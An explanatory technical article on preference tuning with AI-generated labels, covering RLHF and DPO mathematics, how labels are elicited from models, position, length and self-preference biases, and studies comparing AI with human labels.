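# AI-generated preference labels and repeated self-training of language models

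## Preference tuning and where its labels come from

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a large language model. The first stage trains the model on a vast body of text, after which it can continue almost any passage but may not answer questions well. In preference tuning, a judge compares two answers to each of many thousands of prompts and picks the better one each time. Training then shifts the model towards the kind of answer the judge picks. The judge may be a person, another language model, or the model being trained. Researchers call the judge the labeller and the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning (training by reward).

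Developers don't need a labeller for tasks where a program can check the answer, such as a sum or a piece of code that comes with tests. They can reward correctness directly, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) treats as a separate branch of training. Preference labels are used for what a program can't check in this way, such as tone, helpfulness, harm and the quality of a summary.

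Preference tuning began with human labels on tasks other than language. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked contractors to compare clips of simulated robots and Atari games, each a second or two long, and trained agents on the choices. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to text. They kept to comparisons because people struggled to give consistent absolute scores. The procedure became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In December 2022 the AI company Anthropic replaced some of the human labels with a model's. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained on 182,831 comparisons of harmlessness labelled by a model and 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness labelled by people. Human guidance on harm consisted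 of sixteen written principles and a handful of worked examples. RLHF with AI labels is called RLAIF.

### The pipeline, step by step

The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on prompts with finished answers. Training raises the probability that the model gives to each answer, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Contractors wrote the answers for InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a set of about 13,000 prompts. The SFT model later becomes the starting point of the policy, and a frozen copy of it serves as the reference model.

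Next, the SFT model answers new prompts at least twice each, with some randomness so that the answers differ. The labeller marks one answer as chosen and the other as rejected, and the prompt with its two marked answers is a preference pair. Ouyang and colleagues sped this up by having contractors rank four to nine answers at a time, so that each prompt gave between 6 and 36 pairs. Their contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, which is a useful baseline for judging a model labeller that matches human choices only seven or eight times in ten.

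To learn from pairs, one needs a rule that connects a hidden quality score with a visible choice. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare it with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points predicts who will win. Only the difference matters. Add ten to the score of every answer and no prediction changes, so, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out, pairwise data can never fix a score in absolute terms.

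The formula also implies that a labeller almost never errs when one option is much better than the other. People do make such errors, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the human had answered at random.

From here there are two ways to go. The older one trains a reward model, usually a copy of the SFT model whose last layer gives a single number instead of a next token. With $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, its loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is

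$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

The loss is small when the reward model scores the chosen answer well above the rejected one, and large when it scores the rejected one well above the chosen one. A labeller may also give a soft label, which is the probability $p$ that the first answer is better, instead of picking a winner. The loss term for that pair then becomes $-p\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the first answer's score minus the second's. Christiano and colleagues recorded ties this way, with $p = 1/2$.

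Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy so that its answers score well, under a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. Here, it is calculated by sampling many answers from the policy, dividing the policy's probability of writing each answer by the reference model's, and averaging the logarithms of these ratios. The result is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as the policy concentrates on answers that the reference model rarely produces. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence.

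The policy is penalized for moving away from the SFT model because the reward model was trained only on answers like the SFT model's, and its scores are unreliable for answers far from those. Ziegler and colleagues, who rewarded positive sentiment in one experiment, note that without the penalty the policy would drift into incoherent text. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give a second reason: the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto one type of answer. The penalty guards against over-optimization, in which the training signal keeps improving while the quality it is meant to measure falls.

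The usual algorithm for this stage is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits the size of each update. PPO uses a lot of memory because it keeps four models loaded at once, by Wang and colleagues' count: the policy, the reference, the reward model, and a value model that predicts future reward.

### Direct preference optimization, with numbers

The newer way drops the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution,

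$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The best policy is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward; $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it sums over every possible answer. But turn the equation round and the reward is $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z(x)$, and Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself, the DPO loss:

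$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The KL penalty is still there. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, it enters through the reference model inside the loss.

In an invented example with $\beta=0.1$ and natural logarithms, the reference model assigns a log-probability of −40 to the chosen answer and −38 to the rejected one, so before training the model is more likely to produce the rejected answer.

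| | Log-probability, chosen | Log-probability, rejected | β × log-ratio, chosen | β × log-ratio, rejected | Gap | σ(gap) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (policy = reference) | −40 | −38 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| Chosen up, rejected down | −38 | −41 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.474 |
| Both down | −43 | −46 | −0.3 | −0.8 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.474 |

The second row shows the desired result. Each update to the policy has a weight of one minus σ(gap), so this pair's weight has fallen from 0.5 at the start to 0.38, while a pair in the wrong order would have a weight above 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

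The third row has the same loss, although the chosen answer is now less likely than before training began. DPO's loss falls as the gap between the chosen and rejected answers widens, whether or not the chosen answer becomes more likely. If both answers lose probability, that probability goes to other answers that no labeller looked at.

### Four jobs a model can do

A model can fill four roles in this pipeline. The teacher writes the answers for SFT, the generator writes the two answers in each pair, the labeller picks between them, and the evaluator scores the finished policy. The score is often a win rate, the share of prompts on which the evaluator picks one model's answer over another's. One model may fill several of these roles, and many disputed results depend on which ones it fills.

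In Constitutional AI, the teacher was a helpful assistant that Anthropic had already trained on human feedback. It wrote answers to harmful prompts and then revised them. The resulting SFT model generated the pairs, and a plain pretrained model, no stronger than the model being trained, labelled them for harmlessness. Human crowdworkers did the evaluation.

Many open models from 2023 were trained with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 as the teacher, which wrote the responses for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the stronger GPT-4 as the labeller. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) found that much of the apparent gain from AI labels in this setup was due to the weak teacher. With GPT-3.5 as the teacher, preference tuning beat SFT alone, in most cases by more than ten points of win rate. With GPT-4 as the teacher, SFT alone matched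 or beat that result, and adding GPT-4's labels brought little or no further improvement.

They also deliberately used the same model as labeller and evaluator, to give preference tuning every advantage. That design is fair for their argument but poor for showing that a model has improved. Ziegler and colleagues had already called it "perilous" to evaluate with the same humans who supplied the training labels, because training rewards the policy for exploiting those labellers' quirks. The same risk applies when one model both supplies the labels and evaluates the result.

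An old argument for comparisons is that people find it easier to choose an answer than to write one. This argument also weakens when the labeller is a language model. Sharma and colleagues observe that a comparison can take more computation than writing an answer, because the model has to process two answers along with the prompt.

### Four sources of signal

Developers who use preference tuning have to choose where the labels come from. The sources differ most in what information they add beyond what the policy already has.

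| Source | Who writes the pair | Who decides the winner | What enters from outside the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stronger labeller | Usually the policy; sometimes other models | A more capable model | The stronger model's judgement, and its text too if it writes one of the answers |
| A weaker labeller | Usually the policy | A less capable model | That model's judgement, and through it any human labels in its own training |
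| The policy itself (self-rewarding training) | The policy | The policy, as scorer | Prompts, written criteria and any starting examples; no outside verdict on the pairs |
| Fixed reference answers (self-play fine-tuning, SPIN) | A person or teacher writes one answer, the policy the other | Nobody: the reference answer always wins | The text of the reference answers, and the assumption that they are better |

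A plain label carries at most one bit of information, which of two answers won, while a reference answer is a whole text. Sharma and colleagues illustrate why this can matter with a toy problem of 100 possible actions, in which the teacher's choices are around the 80th percentile of quality and the student's around the 40th. Perfectly accurate labels on half a million pairs of the student's own choices improved the student, but it still did much worse than when it imitated the teacher, because the pairs contained almost no actions good enough to reinforce. They add that labels could take the student past the teacher if the student sometimes produced actions above the 80th percentile. This possibility is the main attraction of labels over imitation, since a labeller can recognise a good answer that no teacher wrote.

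### Whose answers, and how many rounds

A pair is on-policy if the current policy generated both answers, and off-policy if they came from somewhere else, such as an older version of the policy, another model or a public dataset. Liu and colleagues give an off-policy example in which two models answer the question of who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered Jacob Zuma, GPT-4 answered Cyril Ramaphosa with a caution about its last update, and the human preferred GPT-4's answer. Training on this pair would teach little to a policy that already answers correctly and would never generate "Jacob Zuma", whereas an on-policy pair compares two answers the policy might actually generate.

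Basic DPO assumes that the reference model generated the answers in each preference pair. When it did not, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning on the chosen answers and using the resulting model as the reference. This reduces the mismatch but does not remove it.

These early experiments give mixed evidence on how much this matters. Ziegler and colleagues compared a reward model trained only on the original model's samples with one that they kept retraining on fresh samples from the changing policy. On summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred the policy with fresh labels 71% of the time, but on simple matters of style there was no difference. Sharma and colleagues swapped the pairs of two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama and Mistral. Mistral reached a win rate of 71.1% on its own pairs and 68.5% on Llama's, while Llama reached 45.0% on its own and 47.6% on Mistral's. Both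 did slightly better on Mistral's pairs, but the choice of base model made a much larger difference. This was a single round of training, though, and a mismatch could grow more over several.

A round is one pass of generating answers, labelling or pairing them, and training on the result. In a single round, all the pairs are made before training changes the policy, but in later rounds the updated policy generates new answers, so the labels cover its current outputs. Repeated rounds are as old as RLHF on text. Stiennon and colleagues alternated between collecting large batches of human comparisons and retraining on everything collected so far. Ouyang and colleagues said that their labelling and training steps could be repeated indefinitely, though most of their comparisons still came from the SFT models. Using a model as the labeller makes repeated rounds more practical because it avoids most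 of the time and expense of human labelling.

Repeated training changes what the KL penalty limits. If each round takes the previous round's policy as its new reference model, the penalty applies only to that round's change, not to the total distance from the original SFT model. In the ideal case, where the reward stays the same and every round reaches its exact optimum, the solution above compounds, and after $n$ rounds the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{n r/\beta}$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original SFT model. Five rounds at $\beta=0.1$ are then equivalent to one round at $\beta=0.02$, and they amplify the labeller's errors and its good judgements by the same factor of five. Keeping the original SFT model as the reference avoids this compounding but holds the policy close to where it began. If the policy is its own labeller, the reward also changes between rounds,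 because each round of training changes the labeller.

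## Getting a usable preference label from a model

To get a label from a model, a developer turns each pair of responses into a multiple-choice question and reads off how likely the model is to give each answer. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) describe the usual method in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, where they used Google's PaLM 2 models as labellers.

1. Write an instruction that states the task and, if useful, what counts as better. Worked examples can follow it.
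2. Add the prompt and both answers, numbered 1 and 2, and end with words such as "Preferred Summary=", so that the next token is the verdict.
3. Read the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens "1" and "2".
4. Normalize them: turn both into probabilities and divide each by their sum.
5. Swap the two answers, repeat the steps, and average the two results for the same answer.

Suppose answer A comes first, and the model assigns a log-probability of −0.50 to "1" and −1.35 to "2". The corresponding probabilities are 0.61 and 0.26, with the rest spread over tokens that aren't verdicts. Normalizing these two probabilities to sum to 1 gives A a score of 0.70. With the order swapped, A's score is 0.45. The soft label is the average of the two scores, 0.575.

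The two orders gave opposite winners, so a developer who asked only once would have recorded either a fairly clear win for A or a narrow win for B, depending on which answer came first. The average leans slightly towards A. It corresponds to a Bradley-Terry score gap of 0.30, whereas a label of 0.70 would have corresponded to a gap of 0.85.

### Soft, hard and clamped labels

The developer can train on 0.575 directly, as a soft label, or round it to a win for A, which is a hard label. With the soft label, the reward model's loss is lowest when its predicted probability equals the label, so training stops widening the gap between the two responses' scores at 0.30. With a hard label, training keeps widening the gap, and a near-tie pushes the scores apart as strongly as an obvious win. Basic DPO takes only a winner and a loser, so using soft labels requires a second term in its loss, like the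 one in the reward model's loss.

In Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues got much better results from soft labels than from hard ones, though they judged this by reading outputs rather than by measurement. They suspect this was because the labeller's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning verdicts given with 80% probability were right about 80% of the time.

"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" varied the question put to the labeller by drawing one of sixteen principles at random for each comparison. One principle is to choose the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. Varying the principle made the reward model more robust than using the same one throughout.

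Bai and colleagues also tried chain of thought, in which the labeller writes out its reasoning before the verdict. The reasoning usually names a winner, so the verdict's probability is then close to 0 or 1, however close the pair was. They therefore clamped these labels, setting anything above 60% to 60% and anything below 40% to 40%. A looser clamp of 20–80% helped slightly, and 40–60% helped more. Policies trained without a clamp learned to give more extreme answers. The tighter clamp limits the target score gap for any one label to about 0.41. It discards the labeller's confidence, but that confidence came from the format and was a poor measure of how much the answers differed.

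Averaging the verdicts from several sampled chains of thought might recover some of the lost uncertainty, but the evidence conflicts. Bai and colleagues saw a small gain from five samples. Lee and colleagues saw only losses. Their accuracy on summaries fell from 78.0% with one deterministic chain to 76.2% with sixteen chains sampled with a little randomness, and to 72.8% with sixteen sampled with a lot. They suspect that random sampling produces worse reasoning. A single deterministic chain takes less compute and, on this evidence, is the safer default.

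### How much the wording matters

Lee and colleagues judged prompts by label accuracy, the share of pairs on which the labeller's rounded label matches the human one. They used 3,000 to 4,000 pairs for each of three tasks: summaries of Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. The base prompt is little more than a question about which answer is better. The detailed prompt resembles the instructions given to human annotators.

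| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Base, two examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Base, chain of thought | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, two examples | 76.3% | 67.3% | 71.6% |
| Detailed, eight examples | 69.8% | not tested | not tested |
| Detailed, chain of thought | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |

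The best prompt for each task beat the base prompt by 1.9 points on summaries, 1.3 on helpfulness and 2.7 on harmlessness. (The paper's prose gives 1.7 for harmlessness, which doesn't match its table.) No single prompt was best on all three tasks. Chain of thought helped most consistently, while examples helped only on harmlessness, and using eight of them made the labels for summaries much worse. The written reasoning isn't always sound. In one case, the model marked a summary down for saying that the writer's girlfriend had graduated from college, which wasn't in the summary.

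The choice of model mattered far more than the wording of the prompt. On summaries, accuracy fell from 78.0% with the large PaLM 2 to 73.8% with the small and 62.7% with the extra-small. Lee and colleagues compared the 78.0% with the 73–77% agreement rate among people on the same dataset. That comparison probably favors the model, because they kept only the summary pairs on which the human annotator was confident.

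Small gains in accuracy may still matter, since 59% of the time human evaluators preferred a policy trained on labels with 78.0% accuracy to one trained on labels with 76.1% accuracy. Yet the preferred policy's reward model agreed with held-out human labels less often than the other policy's did (74.2% against 77.9%). Accuracy is a good way to rule out a bad labeller, but not to choose between two decent ones.

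### Scoring one answer at a time

A labeller can also score each answer alone, and the developer then pairs a high scorer with a low scorer. Scoring eight answers takes eight calls, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 56. But the scores may not match direct comparisons. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) note in *LLMs-as-Judges* that an answer scored 5 may lose to one scored 4 when the model sees both, and that a model making pairwise choices can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

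Lee and colleagues asked the model to score an answer from 1 to 10 and read the probability of each possible score, as they had with the two verdict tokens. They then multiplied each score by its probability and added the results to get an expected score. If the model puts 20% on 6, 50% on 7 and 30% on 8, the expected score is 7.1. Two answers whose most likely score is 7 can therefore have different expected scores. They rescaled the expected score to between −1 and 1 and used it directly as the reward in reinforcement learning, with no reward model.

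*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used a prompt that scores an answer out of five by adding up points. An answer earns one point for being relevant, another for covering a substantial part of the question, and further points for usefulness, clarity and expert quality. The model writes a short justification and then the total. With the same lightly fine-tuned Llama 2 70B as the labeller, this prompt reached 65.1% pairwise accuracy against human rankings, compared with 26.6% for an older prompt that described each of the five grades as a separate category. Yuan and colleagues think the additive prompt was easier for the model to break into parts.

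A figure of 26.6% is well below the 50% expected from a coin flip. Ties are a likely cause, since two answers with the same score don't reproduce the human order. But ties can't fully explain it, because the older prompt's scores also had a negative rank correlation with the human rankings (−0.18, against 0.25 for the additive prompt).

Garg, Singh and colleagues (*IPO*, 2025) also had problems with ties on five-point scores, especially in small models. They instead asked the model whether an answer was suitable, yes or no, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. On RewardBench, a public set of answer pairs with known winners, Qwen-2.5-7B reached 77.7% with this method and 49.8% with five-point scores. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the figures were 71.5% and 24.4%.

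These results favour reading probabilities over taking the model's single written score. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *AIR*, where they trained policies on the labels and ran them on benchmarks. Their labeller, Llama-3.1-70B, scored answers from 0 to 9. Policies trained on its most likely score averaged 1.4 points higher than those trained on probability-weighted scores, and 1.9 points higher than those trained on the mean of five sampled scores. Scoring one answer at a time also worked better than showing the labeller two (43.5 against 41.5). Ties may explain the disagreement. A 70-billion-parameter model using a ten-point scale should produce fewer ties than a small model using a five-point one, so it has less to gain from fractional scores. A developer can count the ties in a few hundred scored pairs before choosing a method.

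### Written rubrics

A rubric is a written list of criteria for the labeller to apply. The additive scale is a rubric, and so is the detailed summary prompt used by Lee and colleagues, which defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. That prompt raised the labeller's accuracy by 1.3 points on summaries but made little difference on the two dialogue tasks. Lee and colleagues suggest that summarization is the more complex task, so there was more to explain in the prompt.

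The rubric has to fit the task. Garg and colleagues wrote separate prompts for chat, code, mathematics and safety, then deliberately mixed up which prompt went with which task. Qwen-2.5-7B's average accuracy dropped from 77.7% to 58.4%, and its safety accuracy dropped from 93.2% to 57.9%.

More detailed labelling guidelines don't always help. He et al. had a language model write fine-grained guidelines for each task, and policies trained on the resulting labels scored 0.9 points lower than policies trained on labels made with coarse guidelines. Coarse guidelines did no better than none. The researchers suspect that checklists narrow what the labeller considers. But they tried guidelines only when the labeller saw two answers at once, and a model wrote the detailed ones, so we can infer little from the result about a short rubric that a person writes for scoring single answers.

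A rubric does not remove the biases that affect other formats. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports position bias in rubric-based judging, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work by Pombal and colleagues, which found that models grading by rubric favoured answers from their own model family.

### Position bias

Position bias is a tendency to pick an answer because of its position in the prompt. One common measure is the flip rate, the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the answers swap places. The other is how often the first answer wins when every pair is run in both orders. Each answer comes first exactly once, so an unbiased labeller picks the first answer 50% of the time, and the distance from 50% is the bias.

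*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured this for 21 models in March and April 2026. The table shows seven of them. Position and length bias were measured on MT-Bench, a set of answer pairs with expert human preferences. JudgeBench contains pairs in which one answer is objectively correct.

| Labeller | Agreement, MT-Bench | Agreement, JudgeBench | Position bias | Length correlation |
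|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% | 0.038 | 0.001 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.2% | 83.1% | 0.041 | 0.007 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 81.2% | 0.083 | 0.002 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84.5% | 79.1% | 0.094 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 80.4% | 0.125 | 0.001 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 64.5% | 0.192 | 0.001 |

A bias of 0.192 means one position won about 69% of the time. Large recent models are generally less biased, but GPT-5.4 has twice the bias of the much cheaper Haiku. Repeating the same question doesn't expose this bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts on every run, yet they were the two most biased models in the study.

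A low figure on one dataset doesn't guarantee a low figure on another. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested Haiku 4.5 on summaries and found 908 pairs on which the order affected the verdict. Haiku picked the second answer both times in 794 of them and the first both times in only one. The direction of the bias can also change. GPT-4o-mini strongly favoured the second answer in that study, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it favoured the first on 21 of 29 questions. The prompts and tasks differed, and 29 questions is a small sample, but a developer still can't apply a correction based on someone else's measurements to new data.

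Swapping the order of the answers measures position bias on each pair, so no separate estimate of the bias is needed. But if the model gives the second position 98% whatever the answers are, the average is exactly 0.5 and the label shows no preference. In the tests of Lee and colleagues, the extra-small PaLM 2 picked the same position in both orders on 56% of pairs, against 18% for the large one, so more than half of the small model's calls gave almost no information about which answer was better. Position bias is also strongest when the answers are close in quality, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), and two answers sampled from the same policy often are.

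### Length bias and self-preference

Length bias is a preference for longer answers regardless of their content. Norman and colleagues measured it as the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length, and found less than 0.011 for all 21 models, far below what studies from 2023 had reported. This evidence is encouraging but thin, because it covers only one dataset and one prompt. The measure also doesn't hold quality fixed, so length bias could go undetected if the longer answers happened to be worse.

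Lee and colleagues corrected for length in human comparisons of their policies by fitting a curve that predicts the winner from the ratio of the two answers' lengths, then reading off the prediction for answers of equal length. The same method works on a labeller. People also tend to favour longer answers, so the labeller's own bias is only the difference between its curve and one fitted to human labels on the same pairs.

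Self-preference is harder to measure, because a strong model that favours its own answers may be right. Newer measures therefore compare a model's rating of its own answer with other ratings of the same answer. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a trusted outside score from the score a model gives its own answer. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares the rank a model gives its own answer with the average rank from other models.

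Even these measures can count confusion as favouritism. A model that got a question wrong is often a poor judge of answers to it, and may vote for its own wrong answer by accident. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues measured how likely a model was to vote for its own answer when that answer was the worse one. They then replaced it with an equally bad answer from another model, measured again, and counted only the difference as self-preference. On open-ended questions, Qwen 2.5 7B gave its own worse answers a 37.6% chance of winning, but only 4.9 percentage points of that remained after the control. About half of the earlier findings they retested lost statistical significance.

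What remained increased with model size, at least within the Qwen 2.5 family on that dataset, from nothing at 3 billion parameters to 9.2 points at 14 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion. For newer models, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports raw gaps in both directions. GPT-5.5 scored its own answers 0.86 points above others' and Claude Opus 4.7 scored its own 0.51 above, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 below. The paper reports that the apparent self-preference disappeared with controls, and that telling a model who wrote an answer biases its score. The labelling prompt should therefore never name the answer's author.

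Part of the effect may come from the text's predictability rather than its authorship. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes earlier work by Wataoka and colleagues in which models favoured any text they found easy to predict, and a model's own text is usually the easiest. The problem is small when the policy writes both answers and an unrelated model labels them. It matters when one answer comes from the labeller or a closely related model, and the simplest remedy is then a labeller from another model family.

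### Checking a labeller against people

Published rankings are a poor guide to how a labeller will do on new data. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of the 21 models on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. A developer should therefore draw a few hundred pairs of responses from the policy's outputs, have people label them, and run the labeller on each pair in both orders. A second person should also label some of the pairs, to give a baseline of human agreement.

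The developer can use this one sample to check label accuracy, the flip rate, the length curves, and calibration. To check calibration, the developer groups the soft labels by value and compares them with people's choices. Where the labels are 0.8, for example, people should have chosen the favoured answer about 80% of the time. If they chose it only 65% of the time, the labels are overconfident and need clamping or rescaling.

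Raw accuracy looks better than it is, since guessing already gets half the pairs right. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. With two equally common verdicts, 78% accuracy gives a kappa of 0.56 and 62.7% gives 0.25. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that about 85% agreement went with a kappa of only 0.48. Chance alone would bring it down to 0.70, and the rest of the drop probably comes from ties, which their agreement rate leaves out.

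Then there is sampling error. For accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent pairs, the 95% margin is roughly $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At 75% accuracy it is as follows:

| Human-labelled pairs | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±8.5 points |
| 300 | ±4.9 points |
| 500 | ±3.8 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.7 points |

Three hundred pairs are enough to tell a 78% labeller from a 63% one, but not to choose between prompts. Running both prompts on the same pairs helps, because only the pairs where they disagree affect the difference. If they disagree on a tenth of the pairs, the margin of error on the difference is about $1.96\sqrt{0.1/n}$, or 3.6 points with 300 pairs. Lee and colleagues' best summary prompt gained 1.9 points, and it takes about 1,100 pairs to reduce the margin to that size.

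## Labels from a stronger model

A large model's labels may match people's on 78% of pairs, but a developer needs to know whether people like the policy trained on them. Lee and colleagues tested this by training two policies from PaLM 2 Extra-Small that differed in little except their labels. Human annotators labelled the pairs for one policy, and the much larger PaLM 2 Large labelled the same pairs for the other, using the best prompt the researchers had found for each task.

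The data came to about 92,000 pairs of summaries and more than 40,000 pairs each for helpful and harmless dialogue. Each set of labels was used to train an extra-small reward model. Human raters ranked the trained policies' summaries and helpful answers side by side. For harmlessness, they marked each answer separately as harmful or harmless, because many were equally safe and so hard to rank. Three raters judged every item.

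| Human ratings | As rated | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, AI labels over SFT | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries, human labels over SFT | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries, AI labels over human labels | 50% | 47% |
| Helpfulness, AI labels over SFT | 63% | 61% |
| Helpfulness, human labels over SFT | 64% | 61% |
| Helpfulness, AI labels over human labels | 52% | 50% |
| Harmless answers, SFT | 64% | 64% |
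| Harmless answers, human labels | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless answers, AI labels | 88% | 91% |

There was no statistically significant difference between the two kinds of label on summaries or helpfulness, but the AI labels did significantly better on harmlessness.

Length accounts for more than half of the gain on summaries. The SFT model's summaries averaged 132 characters, while both trained policies wrote more than 160. Correcting for length affects both policies about equally, so they remain tied, but their improvement over SFT is much smaller than it appears from the 71% win rate. Lee and colleagues also tried a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, but after correcting for length they found no meaningful improvement from either human or AI labels. Combining the two kinds of label did not help either. A policy trained on both beat SFT 71% of the time, against 74% for human labels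 alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

The tie is a little odd, because the reward models were not equally accurate. On summaries, the model trained on human labels matched held-out human choices 79.3% of the time, and the one trained on AI labels 74.2%. The gap was wider on helpfulness (76.0% against 67.8%). But the held-out choices came from the same source as the human training labels, so some of the human-label model's accuracy may come from learning those annotators' habits, which wouldn't make new raters rate its policy any higher.

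### A labeller no bigger than the policy

PaLM 2 Large was far more capable than the policy it labelled for, so Lee and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with an instruction-tuned PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the labeller. Label accuracy fell from 78.0% to 62.7%, but people still preferred the new policy to the SFT model 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the policy trained on PaLM 2 Large's labels. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time (p = 0.07). After the correction for length, people preferred each policy to the SFT model 59% of the time.

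The small model mislabelled more than a third of the pairs but still trained a good policy, probably in part because many of its errors cancel out. When position bias determined the model's choice, averaging over the two orders gave a label near 0.5, which has little effect on the reward model. Other errors have no consistent direction, so over tens of thousands of pairs they add noise but little bias. The reward model trained on these labels matched human preferences 66.4% of the time, more often than the labels themselves did, though the two rates were measured on different pairs. Averaging can't remove consistent errors, such as a preference for longer answers.

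Lee and colleagues tested this on one task, summarization, which is forgiving because the labeller can read the whole source text. A small labeller may do much worse when the right verdict depends on knowledge it lacks, which they didn't test.

### Scoring answers during training

A reward model's scores get less reliable as training moves the policy away from the answers the reward model learned from, a problem Lee and colleagues call staleness. They tried to avoid it by using the labeller's own 1-to-10 scores as the reward. This takes a call to the labeller for each answer the policy generates in training, so they used the extra-small model as the labeller to save computation.

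People preferred the resulting policy's summaries to SFT's 74% of the time (65% after the length correction). They preferred them to summaries from the policy whose reward model had learned from the same small labeller 60% of the time (56% after the correction). Lee and colleagues suggest that direct scoring helped by avoiding both staleness and the loss of detail when a reward model imitates the labeller. But the labeller also scored single answers instead of comparing two, so the experiment doesn't show which change mattered.

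For the helpfulness task, the scorer and the starting policy were the same checkpoint (saved copy of the model). The trained policy beat the starting policy 66% of the time. Longer responses may account for some of those wins, since Lee and colleagues corrected only the summarization results for length when they tested direct scoring. The scorer stayed frozen in this experiment, whereas self-rewarding training goes further and updates it along with the policy.

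### The gap between teacher and labeller

Developers of open models began using AI labels in 2023, largely through UltraFeedback, a public dataset by Cui, Yuan and colleagues. According to He and colleagues, a pool of language models answered each prompt and GPT-4 judged the answers. In the same year, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues used the dataset to train Zephyr, a chat model built on Mistral 7B. They fine-tuned the model on UltraChat, a set of dialogues written by GPT-3.5, and then ran DPO on the UltraFeedback pairs. In recipes like this one, the large apparent gain from preference tuning could have come from either the preference labels or GPT-4, because both entered the pipeline at the same step.

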